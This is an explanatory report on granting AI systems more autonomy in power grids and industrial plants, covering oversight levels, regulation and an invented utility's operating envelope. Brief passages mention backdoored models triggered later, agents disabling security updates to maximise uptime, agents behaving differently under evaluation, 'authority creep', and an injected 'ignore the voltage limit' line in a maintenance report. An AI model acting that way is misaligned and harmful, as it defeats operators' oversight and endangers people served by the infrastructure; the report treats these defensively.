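# Expanding the autonomy of AI systems in critical infrastructure beyond pilot deployment

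## What changes when an AI system moves from a pilot to routine operation

After a successful pilot of an AI system on a power grid or in a chemical plant, someone has to decide whether the system may do more. The pilot ran for a limited time, in one place or on one function, usually with extra staff watching. Routine operation has none of those limits unless someone writes them in. A Honeywell AI agent has already corrected abnormal situations in a live petrochemical plant with little operator involvement. In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, written for Honeywell, Ford (2026) sees the open question as how much authority operators are prepared to give.

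Critical infrastructure means the assets and systems, physical or virtual, that a society needs for vital functions such as health, safety, security and economic well-being. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) takes this definition from European Union practice and lists the 11 sectors in a 2022 EU directive, including energy, transport, drinking water, wastewater, health and digital infrastructure. Many of these sectors use operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. A system's authority here is what it may do without a new human decision, as distinct from what it is capable of doing.

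### Five levels of autonomy

Adjusting voltage, a routine task on an electricity network, shows how an AI system's authority can grow. Voltage drops along a distribution line as customers draw current and rises where rooftop solar panels feed current in. Equipment at the substation holds the voltage near a target value, called the setpoint, which someone has to change when conditions along the line change. A setpoint that is too low leaves customers at the far end with too little voltage, and one that is too high makes appliances run hot and wear out early.

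| Autonomy level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only monitoring | Reads voltages and flags that one line is running high | Decide whether anything needs doing, and do it |
| Recommendation | Proposes a lower setpoint | Judge the proposal and enter the change themselves |
| Action after approval | Prepares the command and sends it once an operator agrees | Approve or reject each change |
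| Supervised action | Sends the command and displays it | Watch, and interrupt or reverse where necessary |
| Action within limits without routine supervision | Adjusts the setpoint all day inside a fixed band | Set the band, review the records, respond to alarms |

Some of these steps are larger than others. A system that only recommends needs no electronic route to the equipment. A system that acts after approval has one, and a software fault or an intruder can cause unwanted commands to reach the equipment through it. Moving from approval to supervision reverses the default, so a setpoint change that would have been blocked while the operator was on the telephone goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Sharma and Pursiainen regard this as the crucial distinction among their modes of oversight. They use the common labels "human-in-the-loop" for approval and "human-on-the-loop" for supervision.

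Other scales divide the range differently, and the same word can mean different things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or reaches an action consequential enough to need a signature. This is much looser than approving every setpoint change, so a buyer whose vendor promises "human approval" should ask which actions need it. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Even at the highest level, a utility would normally want more control than that, including the power to narrow the band or cancel a single command.

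### Autonomy has more than one dimension

A single scale of autonomy does not show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. In the voltage example, reading the meters is acquisition, estimating the voltage where no meter exists is analysis, choosing the new setpoint is decision, and sending it is implementation. A utility may fully automate the first two and leave the other two to people. The five levels in the table mostly track the automation of decision and implementation.

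*Humanwashing* (2026) traces the distinction between information and control through the early literature on automation, including a text that treats automating monitoring and automating control as quite independent matters. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) cites earlier work in which automated acquisition and analysis of information improved on unaided human performance even at a reliability as low as 70%. Automated decisions and actions depend more on whether people trust the system appropriately, because the person can usually only comply or refuse. An operator can weigh a doubtful voltage estimate against other readings but has less room to do that with a proposed command. Years of useful service from an analysis tool are therefore weak evidence that the same tool should send commands.

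Scope is another dimension. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends partly on the tools a system has. An unsupervised controller that can move one setpoint by half a percent has high autonomy and little agency, while a controller that can open any breaker in a region but asks permission each time has high agency and little autonomy.

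### Setting permission apart from capability

People choose how much authority a system has. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set an agent's level of autonomy by design, whatever the agent is able to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who all work at ExxonMobil companies, turn a similar idea into a review procedure modeled on the ordinary workplace, where an engineer fully able to do a job may still need someone else's signature. Reviewers first rate what the system can do, and the rating caps the autonomy it may receive. They then choose a permitted level by considering the possible impact, whether anyone can reverse the system's actions, who is accountable and what would limit the damage. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the project goes back for redesign.

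ExxonMobil runs two AI systems with one level less autonomy than they are technically capable of. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do this unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems use, so a person monitors it and approves the consequential steps. The second only advises engineers, who review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year, because nobody can check its outputs against an independent ground truth or undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues explain these choices but report no error rates, and neither system commands physical equipment. The cases are therefore better evidence that a company can keep a system's autonomy below its technical capability than that doing so prevents accidents.

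Writing permission down separately gives staff something to compare the system's behaviour with, which matters because authority can grow without anyone deciding that it should. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), an account of automating network operations at Microsoft Azure, calls this "authority creep" and treats it as the characteristic failure of autonomous operation, in which the system gradually acts outside the scope that anyone validated. Separate permission also lets an organisation reduce authority as easily as increase it. Zheng and colleagues note that an organisation can return a system to an advisory role when operating conditions change, without assessing its capability again. If the system itself changes, its capability does need to be reassessed.

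### What a pilot leaves untested

A good pilot is evidence of what an AI system can do under the pilot's conditions, but routine operation brings others, most obviously rare events. A trial of a few months may include no ice storm and no hour when half the sensors stop reporting. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems typically cope with variation that past data can represent, whereas cascading failures go beyond the assumptions in their training. For example, a setpoint that suits a power line in its normal arrangement may be wrong an hour after a crew has rerouted power around a fault. People also perform worse in a crisis, as Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge, because stress narrows their attention and they make more misjudgements. A pilot that included no storm therefore provides no data on whether people or the AI system should be in control during one.

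Changes in staffing are easy to overlook. The people who designed a trial tend to be close at hand while it runs, but not during a night shift a year later. Before the change that Malik describes, the quality of incident resolution varied greatly between engineering shifts. The right action often depended on the time of day, the current load or a recent change, and engineers rarely wrote this down. A pilot that ran beside a well-informed day shift may have drawn on that knowledge without anyone noticing.

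People also watch a system less closely as its novelty fades, so a short trial mainly covers the period when they are most attentive. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users approve actions with less care (rubber-stamping), and Malik describes engineers who begin to ignore a system after too many recommendations or false alarms.

Adding sites changes the kind of error as well as the number. One model installed at ten substations can make the same mistake at all of them within a minute, whereas ten human operators make different mistakes at different times. Companies have good commercial reasons to copy what worked. WAM's *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026) describes one petrochemical group's approach as "build once, scale globally". HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes deployments that already interconnect across sectors and vendors.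 Sharma and Pursiainen identify electricity and digital networks as the hubs where failures often escalate.

The system itself also rarely stays as it was in the trial. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest autonomy level for a particular agent in a particular environment. A change to the model, the tools or the environment can invalidate the certificate, although a minor update might go through a faster review. Pilot results can likewise become invalid when a vendor ships a new version. Even an unchanged model can stop matching the plant as equipment ages and loads shift. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) identifies this model drift and coordination failures as the main ways that control by AI agents goes wrong.

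Vulnerability to deliberate attack is the hardest of these gaps to close with more operating time. Sharma and Pursiainen describe adversaries who poison training data or implant a backdoor, so that the compromised model appears to work normally until a trigger activates it. Even a long operating record without failures is almost no evidence against such a backdoor.

### What the person who approves was supplying

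Suppose that during the pilot an operator approved every setpoint change, and that her approval served three purposes. She checked whether the reason for each change made sense. She took into account information the system lacked, such as the fact that a crew was working on the line that afternoon. She was also accountable to her managers for the decision if customers lost supply.

Zheng and colleagues keep their field-report system advisory because a reviewer can catch its flawed recommendations and the person who decides remains accountable. Ford observes that a recommendation drawn from isolated data can be technically correct but inappropriate for the actual conditions. CyberScoop, reporting on official guidance about AI in operational technology, gives an example in which a model flags a compressor for abnormal temperature and staff should check the alert against readings on the plant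 floor before they act.

When an organisation removes the approval step, it and the system have to take over all of this work. This is the reason for three gating conditions, which a system must meet before it moves to a higher autonomy level. Transparency of reasoning is the degree to which an operator can see the system's planned action, the reasons for it and the system's confidence in it. Context awareness is the system's ability to take account of actual operating conditions and to detect when they fall outside those it was tested in. Auditability means that someone who was not present can reconstruct what the system did, which inputs it used and whose permission it had.

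None of these fully replaces the operator. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that delegating operational decisions blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners, so a company has to name the person responsible for the overnight setpoint as well as keep a log. Transparency achieves little unless a person or an automatic check compares the system's stated intention with what ought to happen. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* bases higher autonomy on continuous measurement, testing decisions against physical models before they take effect, and explicit policies that limit their scope. Those measures could take over much of the operator's checking and provide some of the context, but they don't settle who is accountable after a blackout.

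*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) makes staged autonomy depend on transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. Its records would cover the agent's objectives and permissions at the start, its actions and tool use during its work, and every human approval or override. The paper mentions incomplete context as a risk but does not make context a pillar. Cheng, Cheng and Siu illustrate the framework with an agent that answers customer email, and they have not tested the framework in operation. The case for treating context as a separate condition is stronger on a network where the safe action depends on which lines are in service that day.

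One objection is that many approvers do this work badly. If an operator was clicking through hundreds of prompts a shift, removing her makes little difference, and the conditions hold the system to a higher standard than she was held to. This objection has some force, and the pilot's records can partly test it. If operators rejected or corrected a fair number of proposals, and were right to, then the good results depended on both the system and the operators, and would probably worsen without the operators. If they changed almost nothing, the system may have produced the results alone, or there may have been errors that nobody caught. An independent check of the outcomes is needed to tell which.

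### Trust and trustworthiness

Discussions of AI in operations often confuse trust, which is a person's or organisation's attitude towards a system, with trustworthiness, which is how far the system will do its job safely and reliably under given conditions. Malik calls the move to autonomous action "fundamentally a trust problem" and reports that organisational approval was hard to obtain even though the system's recommendations had been 94% accurate. The explanation given is that organisations forgive human errors more readily than machine errors and focus on the worst possible failure.

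At 94% accuracy, six in every hundred recommendations were wrong. The network produced about 3,000 incidents a day when the programme began, so a system that handled all of them at that accuracy would take about 180 wrong actions daily. Microsoft initially limited autonomous operation to 12 categories of incident. Whether the remaining errors are tolerable depends on their consequences, which average accuracy does not measure. The public holds water and power companies responsible largely for preventing the worst failures, so managers who focus on those failures may be judging the risk correctly.

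Operators who trust a system more than it deserves stop checking it, and those who trust it too little leave a useful tool idle. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in a given situation. Ford wants companies to treat operator trust as an engineering requirement, but training and a persuasive demonstration can raise trust without changing the system. Whoever approves the setpoint controller needs evidence about the controller itself, and the operators' confidence counts as evidence only to the extent that they have had a real chance to see it fail.

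## What security agencies and regulators ask before AI acts on its own

Few laws yet deal directly with AI in operational technology, such as a voltage controller that acts without approval. Most of the detailed instructions come from cyber security agencies and are voluntary. The European Union has binding rules for some AI systems in critical infrastructure, but the main ones do not apply until December 2027. Nuclear and grid regulators already enforce rules about who may operate equipment, but they wrote most of them for human operators.

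### Official advice on AI in operational technology

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies: the FBI, the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. BP and several security companies contributed. The document creates no legal obligations, and its disclaimer describes every action taken under it as voluntary.

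The agencies are firmest about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. They say LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because they can invent plausible but false answers. By safety they mean preventing physical harm to people and property, as distinct from cyber security. They expect to find predictive machine-learning models in the layers of a plant nearest the equipment, and LLMs mostly in business systems, possibly working on data exported from the plant. Using an LLM to summarise maintenance reports for a planner is consistent with this position, but letting one decide whether to open a relief valve is not. The agencies don't rule out an LLM that proposes a setpoint to an operator, but they warn that false information can lead the person deciding into unsafe conditions too.

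CISA and its partners are less categorical about other kinds of AI. They ask operators to limit, but not rule out, active control by AI without a human in the loop. Their reasons are safety, processing delays and the risk that a problem will escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest human intervention triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the state of the plant. The voltage controller might act alone while its estimate agrees with a separate meter at the far end of the line, and request approval when the two diverge.

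The agencies' advice on network design also makes autonomous action harder to adopt. They prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, or pass it through an intermediary, without giving the AI permanent inbound access. A system that only makes recommendations can work from exported data, but a utility that lets the AI controller send commands gives up part of the separation the agencies want to preserve.

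Testing should begin on dedicated equipment, where testers can quickly repeat rough simulations, and continue on realistic non-production systems that include some real hardware. A system should enter production only after "sufficient" testing, which the agencies do not define, and at first only for more tests. For the voltage controller, that could mean testing on a simulated line, then with a real transformer controller on a test bench, then at one substation.

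They also want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit. The fallback can be conventional automation or manual operation, and staff should know in advance how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators choose the thresholds themselves. For example, a utility could restore the old fixed setpoint whenever two customers' meters read outside the legal range for five minutes, but the guidance would not help it judge whether five minutes was too long.

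The most detailed targets in the guidance are for a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its owner wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. These are business targets for a system that only advises, and the example's only safety target is that false alarms be rare. Elsewhere the agencies give more useful advice, telling operators to compare false alarms with the frequency of real faults. Suppose a real fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000 and a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal hours. Operators will then see about ten false alarms for every real one, even if the detector never misses a fault.

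### What the agencies advise about AI agents

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) as lead author. The guidance deals mainly with LLM-based agents in IT systems and refers readers to the 2025 principles for governance in OT. Its main scope therefore includes an agent that reads alarms, searches manuals and issues commands through software tools, but not a setpoint controller built on a conventional predictive model.

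ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. They worry partly that an agent may meet its goal in a way nobody wanted. For instance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart.

People should approve high-impact actions in advance. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies suggest classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and give resetting systems and deleting critical records as examples of actions where an error would be damaging. On a power network, opening a breaker that supplies a hospital would presumably need approval, while requesting a new meter reading would not.

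Agents should also stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is a sensible default for office work, but stopping can be unsafe when the agent controls equipment that keeps running. If the voltage controller stops and leaves the setpoint at a low value chosen for midday sunshine, customers at the end of the line may have too little voltage by evening. A utility that follows this advice also needs the conventional fallback that CISA recommends.

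A short passage on progressive deployment comes closest to explaining what would justify more autonomy. The agencies advise organisations to increase an agent's access and independence in phases, keep human oversight, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce its scope. The aim is to limit risk until operators and users are more familiar with the application and understand its limitations. The agencies do not specify a minimum period of operation, an acceptable error rate or the conditions that the evaluation must cover. Familiarity is also a weak criterion, because control-room staff can grow comfortable with an agent that has never operated during a storm.

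ASD's ACSC and its partners have doubts about current evaluations. Results can change with small differences in wording, vary from one scenario to another and only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies think these problems make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. They add that LLM-based agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Until evaluation methods improve, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. If they are right, a good evaluation result can support a small increase in autonomy that the operator can undo, but is poor grounds for a large one.

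### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes detailed duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives as examples systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Annex III does not list petrochemical plants, but AI in some of their equipment can be high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as pressure equipment.

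The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

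That exception could decide the status of the voltage controller. A vendor may sell it to reduce energy losses, which is performance optimisation, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could raise the voltage enough to start a fire. The vendor might argue that a malfunction endangers nobody because a separate protective device would disconnect the line first. The amended definition does not settle whether that argument works. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. A utility in doubt should start with those guidelines.

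The Act classifies an AI system by its function and the consequences of its failure, with little weight given to its autonomy. A system that only warns staff of dangerous water pressure can be high-risk, while one that adjusts pumps on its own to save electricity may not be, if its failure would endanger no one. A utility therefore can't use the Act's categories to decide which systems need a person's approval before they act.

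### Logs, transparency and oversight under the Act

The provider, usually the vendor, has most of the duties for high-risk systems. The utility is normally the "deployer" and has fewer duties. If a utility changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, the utility also takes on the provider's duties. This could happen if engineers began relying on an energy-saving controller to prevent dangerous voltages.

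Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers have a matching duty. Six months is short for infrastructure, because an error that matters only in freezing weather may go unnoticed until the following winter. By then, the utility could lawfully have deleted the relevant records unless another rule required it to keep them.

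Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 doesn't require approval of every action, so an operator who watches the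 controller and can reverse its commands could satisfy it. Letting the system act without routine supervision is harder to reconcile with effective oversight, and a utility would have to show that its alarms reach someone with time to respond.

In critical infrastructure, the provider generally checks its own compliance with these requirements, without an outside assessor. However, the Act limits how long a provider can test a high-risk system in real conditions before placing it on the market. The limit is six months, which can be extended once by another six. A six-month trial that starts in April ends before the worst of the winter, so a provider that wants evidence from all four seasons needs the extension.

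### When the EU duties begin

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amendment published on 24 July 2026 and in force since 27 July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in Annex III, including those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. Legislators explained the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12 to 14 and 19.

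Many systems in service before the relevant date will stay exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly after it. The preamble to the amendment extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A utility that installs a high-risk controller at one substation in early 2027 could therefore add identical units at nine others in 2028 without triggering the new duties. Giving the controller more authority through an existing setting might not count as a design change either, even though it could add more risk than a new software version would. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, which may affect municipal water and power companies.

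Every provider and deployer must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate or use AI systems. The European Union has clarified that this does not require them to guarantee a specific level of knowledge.

### Rules for nuclear plants and power grids

American nuclear regulations have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described a scale that runs from no AI, through machine assistance for human decisions, to full autonomy, and said that higher levels might need closer regulatory scrutiny. A presidential order of May 2025 told the Commission to revise all its regulations, so a plant operator has to check the current wording before relying on either the rule or the plan.

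The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards that require certified system operators in the posts that run the high-voltage network in real time. NERC's cyber security standards also require utilities to test many changes to their most critical control systems, but mainly to make sure that security protections still work, so a setpoint controller could pass such a test and still choose bad setpoints. Local distribution lines, where the voltage controller would work, mostly lie outside NERC's authority and come under state or provincial regulators.

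### How the conditions compare

| Condition | Who sets it | Is it binding? | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep LLMs out of safety decisions | CISA and partners | No | Which software makes each safety decision |
| Test away from live equipment first | CISA and partners | No | Whether tests took place |
| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | CISA and partners | No | Whether control returned at the operator's chosen limits |
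| Have a person approve high-impact actions | ASD's ACSC and partners | No | Whether each action on the operator's list had approval |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | EU AI Act | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Whether the logs exist and how far back they go |
| Enable people to override and stop the system | EU AI Act | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Whether staff can do it in a drill |
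| Staff real-time grid posts with certified operators | NERC | Yes, on the high-voltage network | Operators' certificates |

Outsiders can most easily check the conditions on records, equipment and qualifications. An inspector can count months of logs or ask an operator to press the stop button. It is much harder to check whether a system is good enough to act alone, because those conditions call for "sufficient" testing, "continuous" evaluation and "appropriate" accuracy. Neither the two guidance documents nor the AI Act specifies how many hours, decisions or storms a system must handle before it may be given more autonomy.

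Leaving the figure open is defensible, because a reactor needs a much stricter one than a pump that fills a storage tank. But without a set figure, one utility could widen its controller's authority after two weeks of simulation and another after a full year on a live line, and both could claim to have followed the advice. The operator has to write its own criterion, preferably before the results arrive, and be ready to defend it to a regulator after an accident.

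Voluntary advice can also become binding through a contract. CISA and its partners encourage utilities to negotiate terms that require vendors to disclose the AI in their products, report signs that it can take inappropriate action, and let the operator turn AI features off. A utility could also require test results or notice of model updates in the same contract.

### The operators' case against blanket caution

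Operators have reason to object if regulators or their own managers read the advice as a ban on autonomous action, because waiting for approval can do harm. Voltage on a line with many solar panels can rise within minutes when the clouds clear, and a correction may come too late if a busy operator has to approve it first. In a petrochemical plant like the one where Honeywell's agent runs, a slow response can be dangerous as well as expensive.

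Conventional automation has also acted without approval for decades. Protective relays, for example, disconnect faulty lines far faster than a person could authorise. If a utility requires approval for every action by a learned controller but not for the cruder device it would replace, the utility may keep the worse device. CISA and its partners partly accept this, since they describe lightweight predictive models that already balance loads or maintain a known safe state inside local controllers.

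The operators' case is weaker for LLM-based agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners accept that their advice sacrifices some efficiency, because they don't think anyone can yet validate these agents reliably. Savings don't address that concern, so an operator who disagrees needs a better validation method. Vendors also have an interest in making the savings look large.

For a narrow controller, a utility can measure the harm caused by waiting for human approval. It can run the controller in shadow mode, which records the controller's decisions without carrying them out, while operators continue to approve changes as before. Engineers can then estimate how long customers had voltage outside the legal range because an approval came late, and how often the controller would have made things worse. If late approvals caused 40 hours of bad voltage in a year and the controller's own errors would have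 caused two, the utility has a serious argument for letting it act within a fixed band. If the figures were reversed, they would justify keeping the approval step.

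## Choosing which decisions to hand over and limiting what the system can do

Operators need to decide separately which commands an AI system may carry out, because the same software may be able to propose voltage settings, move customers from one power line to another and disconnect them in a shortage. *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a September 2026 article from the German specialist publisher Haufe, rejects sorting uses by department, such as allowing AI in planning but not in grid control, because a planning tool may change records while a control-room tool only reads them.

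### Four questions about each command

For each command, the operator should ask how bad the worst outcome would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how long a person would have to act and how far the error could spread.

The harm a command can do depends on when it is issued. Closing a switch usually just restores supply, but it can kill someone if a crew is repairing the line.

Reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. An operator can reopen a switch in seconds, but that does not undo a worker's injury. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil regard an AI coding agent's changes as reversible if a version-control system stores them, and control commands for a chemical process as irreversible.

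Waiting for a person to approve a decision can do harm, but so can automating it, because a mistake may do damage faster than anyone can respond. The operator should estimate how long the network can wait for a decision and how quickly a wrong one would do harm, then compare both times with the control room's actual response time at three in the morning.

How far a fault spreads depends on how many customers one command affects and how many commands the system sends before someone notices the fault. A system that decides every five minutes makes 12 decisions an hour at one site and 120 across ten sites.

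Adding the answers into a single score would be a mistake, because a death is unacceptable even if the harm doesn't spread far. A command that could kill someone or black out a town needs either a person's approval or a separate device that prevents that outcome. If the possible harm is minor, slow and reversible, the system can act under supervision. If no person could respond in time, approval and supervision don't help, and the operator has to choose between a well-tested automatic response and none.

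*Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik* (Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German electrical engineering association VDE, also considers whether people can check an output, and favours uses of AI where checking is easy or an error would do little harm. One example is an algorithm that chooses settings for protective relays. Wrong settings could have very serious consequences, and the algorithm includes random steps, so it may give a different answer each time. But engineers can simulate faults across the whole network and confirm that the right relays trip before they install the settings.

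Stiasny and colleagues conclude that AI is usable here despite the stakes. That conclusion is reasonable if the network model is accurate and the simulations include the faults that matter. Several of the team work for companies that sell grid equipment, including Siemens and Hitachi Energy, but the team also recommends that qualified staff keep the final decision.

### Matching oversight to the command

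Sharma and Pursiainen describe four modes of oversight and the tasks that suit each. In the fully automated mode, the system acts without routine human involvement, within preset safety limits and with a fallback. They would use it for routine operation and for tasks that people are too slow to do, such as balancing load within milliseconds or stopping a cascading electrical failure. Human-on-the-loop oversight, where people supervise the system, suits stable operation and predictive maintenance. Human-in-the-loop oversight, where people approve its actions, suits high-consequence decisions such as restoring service after a failure. In the human-in-command mode, people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and make the strategic choices in a crisis. This mode is less distinct from the other three, because someone has to set the limits in those too.

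Operator approval can be worth the delay when a utility is restoring service. After a fault, the utility can often resupply customers from a neighbouring line by closing a switch. If an operator takes five minutes to approve this, customers wait five minutes longer, but a system that closes the switch onto a damaged line may start a fire. During a short circuit, by contrast, the current can destroy equipment in a fraction of a second, before an operator could read the alarm.

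Cascading failures happen very fast, which favours automating the response, but they are also very severe, which favours human approval. Engineers resolve this conflict by deciding in advance at what current a relay should trip, testing the relay and then leaving it to act. This is a good argument for automation, but not necessarily for AI. A relay with a fixed threshold is much easier to test thoroughly than a learned model, and a utility has little reason to replace a relay that works well enough.

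Sharma and Pursiainen support their proposal with reasoning rather than field data, and their categories are broad. Some utilities already let conventional software isolate a fault and resupply healthy sections without approval. This may be acceptable when the software uses a route that engineers have already checked, but much less so when a system devises a new route after a storm. Sharma and Pursiainen expect that systems may need to switch between modes or use several at once.

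### Read access and write access

The first practical boundary is between read access, which only lets a system look at data, and write access, which lets it alter records or send commands.

GridCompanion, an AI agent for grid control rooms from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, has read-only access. It takes data from control and maintenance systems and runs conventional analysis programs to help operators investigate faults, according to the institute's *KI-Assistenz für die Netzleitwarte* (2026). The language model runs on the grid company's own computers and needs no internet connection. Munich's municipal utility, one of three pilot customers, is starting with AI-assisted power flow calculations. GridCompanion's makers call it an agent, but Haufe considers it an assistant in practice because it cannot operate the grid.

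Haufe contrasts GridCompanion with a planning pilot at an unnamed distribution company. The AI system there reads documents such as scanned site plans, requests missing ones on its own and copies details into the planning data, while staff check the results. It moves no equipment, but it has more authority than GridCompanion. For example, it could enter the wrong position for a buried cable, and an excavation crew might later rely on that record.

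Write access should be as narrow as the task allows, and software outside the model has to enforce that limit because instructions in the prompt are not enough. Haufe cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says a language model can't reliably distinguish a document's content from an instruction hidden in it. A maintenance report containing the words "ignore the voltage limit" might therefore change the behaviour of a model that read it. If the system's account has no permission to open breakers, the model can't open them, whatever it reads. Haufe also recommends a fixed stopping point, a log and a named person who can intervene.

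### Sorting three functions at an invented utility

Eastmere Power, an invented electricity distributor, has ten substations. At one of them, an AI system proposes a setpoint for the voltage regulator every five minutes, and an operator approves or rejects each proposal. The regulator is a transformer whose conventional controller raises or lowers the voltage in 0.75-volt steps to keep it close to the setpoint. Eastmere must keep the supply to every customer between 114 and 126 volts.

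If each approval takes a minute, the pilot uses 4.8 hours of operators' time a day. At all ten substations, approvals would take 48 hours a day, enough to occupy two people around the clock. Eastmere therefore wants to know whether the system could act under supervision. It is considering two more functions: feeder switching, which moves customers from one line to another, and load shedding, which disconnects customers when there is too little power.

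| | Voltage settings | Feeder switching | Load shedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Slightly high or low voltage, if limits on the setpoint hold | Death of a worker on a line that the crew believed was dead | Loss of power to medical equipment, or a wider blackout |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes, within minutes | The switching, but not an injury | The disconnection, but not harm during the outage |
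| Time for a person to act | Minutes to hours | Usually minutes | Seconds in an emergency, hours in a forecast shortage |
| Possible spread | One line | Two or more lines | Much of the network |
| Highest level for now | Supervised action, once the system meets the gating conditions | Action after approval | Recommendation in a forecast shortage, no role in an emergency |

Feeder switching and voltage control can sometimes solve the same problem. In simulations by Schäfer and Kummerow, of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, an AI agent consistently relieved overloaded lines by reconfiguring the network or adjusting transformers. But the simulations did not include repair crews, and the danger to crews is Eastmere's main reason for requiring approval for switching. If Eastmere's system can use either method, it should need approval for switching even where it may change voltage without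 approval.

The AI's role in load shedding has to depend on how much time is available. When generation suddenly fails, conventional relays disconnect preselected areas within seconds, and Eastmere has no reason to replace them with a learned model. When a shortage is forecast for the next evening, there is time for the AI to suggest which areas to disconnect and for a person to check the list for hospitals and decide.

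### An operating envelope for voltage settings

An operating envelope states the conditions and limits within which a system may act. Eastmere writes this one for its AI voltage controller:

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted command | Change the setpoint of one regulator, with no access to switches or protection settings |
| Range | 119 to 124 volts |
| Size and rate of change | At most 0.75 volts per decision, 1.5 volts in any hour and 24 changes a day |
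| Check before execution | A physical model must predict 115 to 125 volts for every customer |
| Conditions for stopping | The line is not in its normal arrangement, a crew is working on it, or the meter at the far end has stopped reporting |
| Fallback | A fixed setpoint of 122 volts, after ten minutes without a valid command or whenever an operator chooses |
| Independent protection | A separate device with its own sensor keeps the substation between 117 and 126 volts |
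| Changes to these rules | Only the head of network operations may make them, after a new hazard review |

Limiting the range of setpoints reduces the severity of an error the most. The voltage regulator could physically supply anything from 108 to 132 volts. On a winter evening the voltage falls by 6 volts between the substation and the last customer, while at noon in summer solar panels raise it by 3. A bad setpoint could therefore give that customer as little as 102 volts or as much as 135, which could damage appliances. With setpoints limited to between 119 and 124, the extremes are 113 and 127, each one volt outside the legal range, so the AI's worst mistake does far less harm even though the AI is no more accurate. Google also put limits around the AI that controls cooling in its data centres.

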